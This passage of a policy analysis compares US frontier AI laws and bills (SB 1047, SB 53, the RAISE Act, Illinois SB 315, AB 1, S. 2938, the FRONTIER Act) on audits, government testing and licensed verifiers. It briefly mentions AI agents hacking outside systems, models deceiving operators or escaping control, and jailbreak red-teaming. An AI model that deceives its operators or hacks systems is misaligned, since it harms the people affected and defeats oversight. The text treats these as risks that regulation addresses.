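After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to help California develop what he called workable guardrails. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), supported his view that size alone was a poor basis for regulation, but it also treated outside risk evaluation as a key part of good policy, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

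Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. The main provisions he set out that July covered transparency and whistleblower protection, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. A version from later that summer added a yearly outside audit starting in 2030, but legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote in September. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

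SB 53 kept the parts of SB 1047 that rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose in it how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

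New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly scaled back. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Accounts differ on when New York dropped the audit clause. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state initially passed the requirement, then quietly removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. But the Carnegie Endowment's summary, written a month after the June vote, lists a ban on certain risky releases, transparency rules and incident reports, and mentions outside audits only when discussing a Michigan bill. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the bills, likewise attributes rules on auditor independence to bills in Illinois and Michigan. Lawmakers may therefore have dropped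 the clause before the June vote, not during the later negotiations with Hochul. Either way, neither state's law requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms.

There are reasonable arguments for requiring disclosure alone. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Published frameworks also give outsiders specific commitments to hold a company to, unlike the vague promises of 2023. But much of the evidence about whether a company followed its framework is inside the company. Without an auditor, the state has to rely on the company's own reports, whistleblowers and whatever journalists discover.

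### Illinois, the first state to require audits

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three state laws on frontier developers. Only the third, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), requires outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. A large developer must hire an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

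Representative Daniel Didech had proposed a yearly audit in Illinois in February 2025, more than a year before the state's 2026 law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which he introduced, would also have required a published risk assessment at least every 90 days. The 2026 law requires the audit but has no such publication schedule.

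By then few legislators opposed the bill. The House voted 110–0 for it and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reports. The NYU Stern Center says the technology lobby fought the bill fiercely, but without Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

This comparison of SB 1047 and the three state laws is based on the bill texts, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

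| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties fall on** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, or of costly fine-tuned versions of them | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
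| **State's access to the audit report** | Full report on request | No audit | No audit | Redacted report |
| **Usual deadline for reporting an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **In force** | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits a year later |

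Illinois is stricter than SB 1047 about who may be an auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. The audit report must list the staff involved, their conflicts of interest and their methods. The FRONTIER Act in Congress has similar rules on financial ties and fees.

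Illinois is also stricter than SB 1047 would have been about skipped audits. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to have an audit, even if no harm follows, whereas the large fines in SB 1047 depended on harm or an imminent threat. Still, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and much less for the biggest companies. A bad audit report may hurt a company more through embarrassment than through a fine.

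The redactions will determine how embarrassing the report can be. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. Those precautions make sense for files that a foreign government would want to steal, but withholding the report from the attorney general is harder to defend, since SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full report and exempted it from public records requests.

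The main weakness is that the auditor checks the developer against a framework the developer writes itself. Illinois requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, internal use of models and the use of outside assessors, but it sets no minimum standard for most of them. Larkfield could still pass the audit, though it would have to write more than before. The law also penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises modest.

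The revenue threshold has largely dealt with the old complaint about small developers. In Illinois, a developer that trains a frontier model but has no more than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but it doesn't need an audit. *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reports critics' claims that the law would harm innovation and favor some companies over others. The audit requirement seems unlikely to favor the largest firms, since only they have to pay for one, but it might if business customers came to expect a published audit and smaller rivals felt obliged to buy one too.

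Laws in three states can affect the whole country because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). People outside Illinois will also be able to read the state's public audit reports. A developer could also comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law that requires equivalent audits, if Illinois approved that law as a substitute.

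Other states have moved toward audits without requiring them. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification organizations. California enacted two laws on outside auditors in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) presents them as a mandate, but StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes only a framework for organizations that can assess AI systems and a state registry of auditors.

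### California's bills of December 2026

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The bill would go well beyond the audit requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The state would assign outside evaluators to large frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Developers would have to assess and address severe risks both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

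AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators, which would fix one weakness of the Illinois law, under which the developer picks its own auditor. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1's evaluators as embedded in the company, as Accenture's are at Anthropic. The arrangements differ, however, because Anthropic is Accenture's client.

AB 1 would amend SB 53 and lower its computation threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in SB 1047. The change partly addresses Newsom's 2024 objection about smaller models. It also again raises the question of burdens on start-ups, because a training run of that size could cost around $10 million, which many of them can afford. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, says its meaningful restrictions would apply only to frontier labs. If he is right, the lower threshold would matter mostly for the lighter duties.

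State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, on the same day. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among safety work, research and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. It would also allow the state to limit computing power used for frontier research and to delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Checking a company's computing records takes different skills from testing a model for dangerous abilities, so an evaluator who is good at one may be poor at the other.

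Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills. Mowshowitz writes that they follow recommendations in a recent report from Newsom's administration and in places go further. Congress could override parts of them by passing a law like the Great American AI Act. Newsom will not decide whether to sign them, because his term ends in January 2027.

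## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: compulsory testing by the federal government

The state laws enacted so far leave testing to developers and, in Illinois, to auditors whom the developers hire. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would make the federal government responsible for testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and could not release a model unless they did, but the model would not have to pass the tests.

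### What developers would have to do

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue or spending threshold, and it defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. A start-up that fine-tunes a large open model could therefore have the same duties as the company that trained it. The bill doesn't specify how much modification counts as substantial.

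Each developer would have to participate in the program and hand over whatever the department needed to run it. That could include the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

A developer that refused could not "deploy" the model, which means giving anyone outside the company access to it, whether by selling it or publishing it for download. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Biometric Update expects the fine to hurt even the largest companies, but the minimum might not, since it adds up to $365 million a year, less than 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion.

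The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its tests would be standardized and classified, and would measure how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident," such as a loss of control or a threat to critical infrastructure. Red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. They would also have to try to get the model to ignore its safeguards, using tricks known as jailbreaks that were at least as strong as those the department expected in real use.

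Some of the definitions are too broad to test against. "Loss of control" includes any case in which a system deviates from its operators' rules, such as a chatbot writing 300 words when told to write 200. Every model would meet this definition, so the department would need a narrower one for testing.

The bill is weaker on what happens inside a company. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis from a group that works on preventing catastrophe from superintelligent AI, criticizes the bill for not requiring developers to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. This is only partly right, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, so the department could probably demand information at that stage. But the bill doesn't require developers to announce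 a training run, so the department would have to know whom to ask. A developer could also use an untested model internally indefinitely.

### Would a failed test block a release?

As the bill is worded, a failed test would not block a release. The bill sets no passing score, and it bans release only if the developer has not taken part in the testing program or has not supplied what the department requested. Some press coverage suggests otherwise. Reason (2025), for example, described the bill as requiring developers to submit information for "testing and approval."

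After the tests, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found. It would also recommend containment protocols and other precautions, which the developer could ignore. Suppose the testers found that a new model from Larkfield, the imaginary company with the 20-question safety framework, could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Larkfield could release the model the day after receiving the report without violating this bill. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

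The sponsors left out a passing score because the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data on which to base later rules, and a cut-off chosen before the data was collected would be close to a guess. Still, the bill could have given the department an emergency power for extreme cases without setting a general standard.

The bill doesn't define "participate," so an Energy Secretary who wanted to hold a model back could argue that a developer is not participating until the tests are finished, or could keep asking for more material. The bill has no appeal procedure. A developer could still sue under general administrative law, but the case might outlast the model's commercial life. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because the department would have no formal regulatory power over developers but could demand information under threat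 of heavy penalties. It expects active regulation to follow.

### What the department would report to Congress

Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. In it, the department would summarize the test results, including any signs that models could replicate themselves, deceive their operators or automate AI development. It would also have to propose standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline ways to monitor computing hardware and cloud services continuously, and state whether the work needed a new agency or more money.

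The department would update the recommendation at least once a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization." The MIRI analysis welcomes that clause as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. Biometric Update calls the clause perhaps the most controversial part of the bill.

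If the department took its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months to test models and design a permanent system of regulation before its first report was due. Chemical Facility Security News points out that the department would also have to start without new funding.

The public might learn very little under the bill, because the tests would be classified, the detailed reports would go to the developers, and the text does not require the department to publish its recommendation to Congress. Blumenthal, however, said the bill would provide "the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI while avoiding its pitfalls (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

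The bill also defines an adverse AI incident at length but does not require anyone to report one. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, argues that testing before release is important but that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterward. If a developer took part fully in the program and discovered a serious problem a month after release, the bill would not require it to tell the department unless the department asked.

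### How independent the testing would be

The tests would be independent of the developers, who would not choose their testers, pay them or negotiate what the testers could see. This would make testing more independent than it is under the Illinois law and the voluntary agreements.

The bill does not guarantee that the testers would be independent of the government. The department would have to arrange independent third-party assessments only "to the extent feasible," and it would decide what was feasible. A shortage of money, or of outside experts with security clearances, could be enough to excuse it. The bill also doesn't define "third party." Universities and companies run most of the department's national laboratories under contract, so an official might count a laboratory as a third party even though the department funds and oversees it.

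This matters most when a result is politically awkward. An administration that had praised a company, or quarreled with it, would control the tests and whether the results stayed secret. A second assessment by a body that did not answer to the Energy Secretary would make a bad result harder to hide or exaggerate. The phrase "to the extent feasible" makes that assessment optional in practice. A better draft would require it for at least a sample of models and make the department explain any exception to Congress.

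### Earlier plans, and Gottheimer's

In September 2023, when Hawley and Blumenthal led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology, they published a stricter proposal, a one-page framework for an AI law. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have had to test their models before release and report incidents, and the body could have audited the companies. The bill they introduced two years later does not itself require licenses, though the Energy Department might recommend them.

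Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, led another attempt. In April 2024 he, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. They left open which agency should be responsible and listed the Energy Department among the candidates. In December they and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

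In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called for compulsory review in June 2026, on the day President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. The order "lacks real teeth," according to a statement from his office (*STATEMENT*, 2026). He wanted developers to share a model with the government before releasing it to the public if it had dangerous capabilities, including the potential to create new bioweapons. Relevant operators of critical infrastructure would also get early access.

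Gottheimer's trigger, like the June order's, is a model's capabilities. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it has dangerous capabilities, so such a rule needs a preliminary test to decide which models must be tested. The June order includes that preliminary test only for cyber skills. In September, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, followed up with the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* (2026).

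### Why the Energy Department?

The choice of the Energy Department makes sense because it maintains the country's nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model can help someone design a nuclear bomb, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. A private auditor could not lawfully check the model's answers about weapon design, but scientists at Los Alamos or Livermore could. The department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test the company's Claude models for this kind of risk.

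The laboratories also have secure buildings and staff with clearances, which the program would need because it might hold the weights of every leading American model. Biometric Update adds that the department runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers. A tester with its own computing power doesn't have to run experiments on the developer's machines, where the developer could watch them.

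This argument is strong for nuclear weapons and fairly good for biology and chemistry, which several of the laboratories also study. It is much weaker for other items on the bill's list, such as erosion of civil liberties and harm to the labor market, into which a weapons laboratory has no special insight. CAISI has more experience with frontier models in general, and the bill doesn't say how the two would divide the work.

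The Energy Department also has a conflict of interest. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favored innovation over guardrails and sought faster permits for data centers. The department has offered its own land for such centers. Congress has dealt with this problem before, in the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. The promotional part later became part of the Energy Department.

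### Delay and competition with China

The main objection to the bill is that compulsory testing would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted the White House's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country would lose its edge if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). S. 2938 would let developers go on training models and using them internally, so it is not a moratorium, but it is harder to work out how much it would delay releases.

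| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Department sets up the program | 90 days after enactment |
| Department recommends permanent rules | 360 days after enactment, with yearly updates |
| Department asks a developer for materials | None |
| Department finishes testing a model | None |
| Program ends | 7 years after enactment, unless Congress renews it |

The 90 and 360 days are deadlines for the department, not waiting periods for models. If participating only means signing up and answering requests, a developer with its files ready might be delayed by a few days or not at all. If it means waiting for the tests, the delay could be any length, and an unfunded program would probably be slow.

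The bill also fails to give the release ban a separate starting date, so the ban would apply from enactment, when there might be no program to participate in. Read literally, the bill would stop every release above the threshold for up to 90 days. A court would probably avoid that reading, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

The June executive order's 30-day limit on voluntary reviews is a more realistic basis for estimating the delay. If the department took 30 days to review each model and a developer released a new one every three months, each release would come 30 days later than originally scheduled. The delays would not add up to 120 days a year, because the developer could train its next model during the review. A 30-day delay would cut a three-month lead over Chinese companies in released products by about a third. It would not reduce a lead in the models that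 developers use for their own research, which may matter more in the long run.

The burden would still fall more heavily on American developers. On paper the ban applies to anyone who releases a covered model in American interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company with American customers would also have to cooperate. But such a company seems unlikely to send its training data to an American weapons laboratory, and the government would struggle to fine it if it had no assets in the United States. American developers would have to wait even before selling abroad, where they would compete with Chinese companies that had not waited.

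Collecting the weights of several companies' best models in one program would also create an attractive target for Chinese spies, and the bill has no rules on how the department should store the weights. The department's laboratories are used to guarding secrets, but testing a model on the developer's premises would be safer when the testers don't need a copy.

The sponsors have mostly replied by stressing the danger. Hawley said at the launch that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI." That explains why he would accept some delay, but not how much. He made a better argument in September 2026, when he told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it." A statute might even make delays shorter and more predictable than they are under informal requests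 like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

The bill sets no deadline for the testers, so it would not guarantee prompt testing. A rule allowing a developer to release its model if the department has not finished within, say, 30 days would answer most of the objection about delay. But it would also let developers release some models before testing was finished, so it would work only if Congress paid for enough testers.

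Supporters of the bill also cite China as a reason to pass it. In its analysis, MIRI argues that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten everyone, so monitoring American companies isn't enough. MIRI wants the department's recommendations to cover international agreements, and expects a working domestic testing program to make the United States more credible in negotiating them. That credibility would not compensate a developer for a lost month of sales, and its value depends on China being willing to negotiate.

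### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill had been in the Senate Commerce Committee for almost a year when its sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. The week before, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten humanity's existence. The senators argued that recent break-ins by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

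The leaders were not persuaded. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, Solender reports. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no solution far enough along to get a vote. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a different AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, as was Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that has S. 2938. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax."

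A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate on September 16 to demand mandatory, independent audits of AI models. One of the groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), had praised S. 2938 when the bill was introduced. The letter asked for more than the bill offers, including binding safety standards set by the government.

On September 30, the day after six executives signed the White House accord, Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for the bill. Hawley's fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China.

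Hawley spent much of the hearing on a different idea, making companies pay for the damage their agents do. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would hold the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Liability could give developers a reason to test more carefully, but it would not give the government access to a model before something went wrong.

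S. 2938 had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

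## The FRONTIER Act: audits and assessments by licensed private organizations

While the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the government in charge of testing AI models, the FRONTIER Act would make the biggest developers hire private organizations to judge their precautions. The government would license those organizations and write the rules for them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026, with two cosponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act, which the two had circulated as a draft in June. OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US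 HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the proposal, but this section describes the July text.

### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed licensed private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, before ChatGPT was released. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and is now at Anthropic, one of the companies that the verifiers would probably assess. Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had developed the underlying theory in an earlier book on regulating the global economy. Clark and Hadfield argued that governments move too slowly and have too little money to keep up with AI, and that self-regulation is quicker but lets companies with a conflict of interest decide how much risk the public should bear.

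*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes dividing regulation between the government and a new kind of private regulator. In banking, for example, the government would set a required outcome, such as a limit on how often banks approve fraudulent transactions. It would license private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome, and require every bank to buy the services of one. Because the regulators would compete for business, they would have a reason to invent better methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. The government would audit the regulators and could withdraw their licenses.

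Judging verifiers by outcomes works best when the outcomes happen often enough to count. A government could compare two regulators of banks by counting the frauds at their clients, but catastrophes are too rare to compare verifiers of AI developers this way. A careless verifier might have the same clean record as a careful one for years. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), says the government could revoke a license "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field." For catastrophic risk, that evidence would mostly be near misses. The bill would provide some of it by requiring every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours.

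Hadfield and Fathom helped turn the theory into legislation. An early attempt was California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. It would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained a defense against some lawsuits. In a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Hadfield mentions bills, studies and pilots from California to Connecticut. She thinks an opt-in market suits everyday risks, such as a chatbot steering a teenager toward self-harm, but that catastrophic risks are too serious for oversight to be optional.

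An opt-in market also has trouble attracting the developers with the worst precautions, which is presumably why SB 813 offered participating developers legal protection. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the biggest developers, so it doesn't need to reward them for taking part, and it gives legal protection to the verifiers instead.

Hadfield favors private verifiers over CAISI mainly because adequate tests do not exist yet. She expects a compulsory market to draw money and talent into inventing them. She writes that the strongest independent work now comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

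The market might be smaller than she hopes. If five developers each paid an IVO $20 million a year, the total would be $100 million. The June draft would have authorized the same annual amount for CAISI, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Private firms may still have an advantage in hiring because they can pay more than the government. King, who supports the bill, wants Congress to fund CAISI as well, so it can develop methods for everyone to use.

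### Which developers would need which check

The bill sorts developers by their total revenue and total spending on AI over the preceding 36 months, counting their affiliates. The $5 billion revenue threshold for the top tier therefore works out at about $1.7 billion a year.

| Tier | Size over the preceding 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it has trained or started training a model above 10^26 operations | None |
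| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit, plus an IVO's assessment at least every six months |

Every frontier developer would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Large developers would normally also send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

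A developer must meet both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold to enter a tier. A developer with $4 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending would therefore count only as "large", even though its spending is twice what the top tier requires. It would need a yearly compliance audit, but no outside organization would have to assess whether its precautions were good enough. A research company with $20 billion in spending and no revenue would need neither.

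The sponsors wanted to spare small companies the burden of regulation. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill would leave start-ups free to build technology instead of navigating red tape. Sparing small companies is a good reason for a spending threshold, but a start-up that can spend $20 billion can afford an assessor. A company without customers exposes fewer people to its products, but its models could still escape its control or be stolen, which is why the bill covers internal use.

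King would put a developer in the top tier if it met either test. That would cover the research company, but it could also cover a bank with $200 billion in revenue that trained a single frontier model for $150 million. The spending test alone would cover the research company but not the bank.

The Under Secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, as with the computation threshold. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd because such advances are usually a reason to lower a computation threshold. King proposes letting the Under Secretary lower the computation threshold as well as raise it, or also covering any model that scores high enough on official tests of dangerous abilities.

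### How an assessment would work

An applicant for an IVO license would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing the tests and methods it would use, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe corrections, and who would do the work. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models the applicant would assess. Read strictly, the second requirement would be very hard to meet while the science of testing is so immature.

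The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified had inadequate safeguards. It would have a defense if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This defense is sensible because it gives the IVO a reason to report problems in writing.

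Each very large developer would choose a licensed IVO and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality rules, and the IVO would have to disclose any material limit on its access in its report. Compliance auditors would work under tighter restrictions. A developer could make them read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes.

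Hadfield describes verification under the June draft as a "crash test of the products themselves." The July bill does not guarantee such a test. It defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and precautions, which an IVO could conceivably complete without running a model. The Under Secretary would probably still require model evaluations, either in the rules for assessments or as a condition of a license.

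The bill sets a tight schedule for responding to a report. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company with the 20-question safety framework, has become a very large developer, and its IVO finishes a report on June 1.

1. On June 1 the IVO sends the report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkfield cannot bury it.
2. By June 15 Larkfield tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
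3. By June 22 the IVO gives Larkfield a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By July 1 Larkfield sends the opinion and a summary of the main findings to the Under Secretary. It also publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

Larkfield would not have to publish the IVO's June 22 opinion, so the public might learn that the IVO had found a serious weakness in the precautions from May, but not whether it thought Larkfield's solution would work. The federal government could read everything and review redactions that seemed too broad.

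Because AI changes quickly, the bill provides two ways to get a report before the usual six months have passed. An IVO that decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a major change to a model.

Neither provision requires an assessment before release, so Larkfield could release a new model in August and receive its IVO's assessment in December. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves the decision to release a risky model with the developer.

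Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The bill would make developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. But it would not specifically require developers to record their safety decisions as they made them, so an IVO might have to reconstruct the decisions behind a rushed launch from emails and memories. The Under Secretary could add such a duty to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

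### What would follow from a bad assessment

A developer that failed to hire an IVO, denied it access or missed a reporting deadline could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opted in to the system could sue to collect it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

The bill sets no fine for failing the assessment itself. The developer must describe what it intends to do about the recommended corrections, but no provision clearly obliges it to carry them out. Larkfield could apparently reply that it intended to do nothing, receive an opinion that this was inadequate, send the opinion to the Under Secretary on time, and owe no fine. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action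 or loss of license." But that phrase may refer only to IVOs, since developers don't hold licenses under the bill.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is positive about the bill but wants its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors could start with the duty to make corrections. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

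If an IVO concludes that a catastrophe from an inadequately protected model is imminent, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

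The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk requires only a material chance of disaster. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model presents such a risk today even if any disaster is probably years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but it generally could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. A developer that releases a new model every three months could lose half of a model's time as its newest product before a judge reviewed the case.

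The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. According to Hadfield, the government cited national security, and Anthropic objected that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to disclose the evidence to the developer at a hearing and show that it supported the order. But officials would have to use an emergency order only if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's reason, so they could try to avoid the requirement by citing a different reason.

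Emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer, but only very large developers would have an IVO with a duty to warn of danger. For the company with $20 billion in spending and $4 billion in revenue, the Secretary would depend on incident reports, whistleblowers and the company's own summaries.

### When the first assessment would be due

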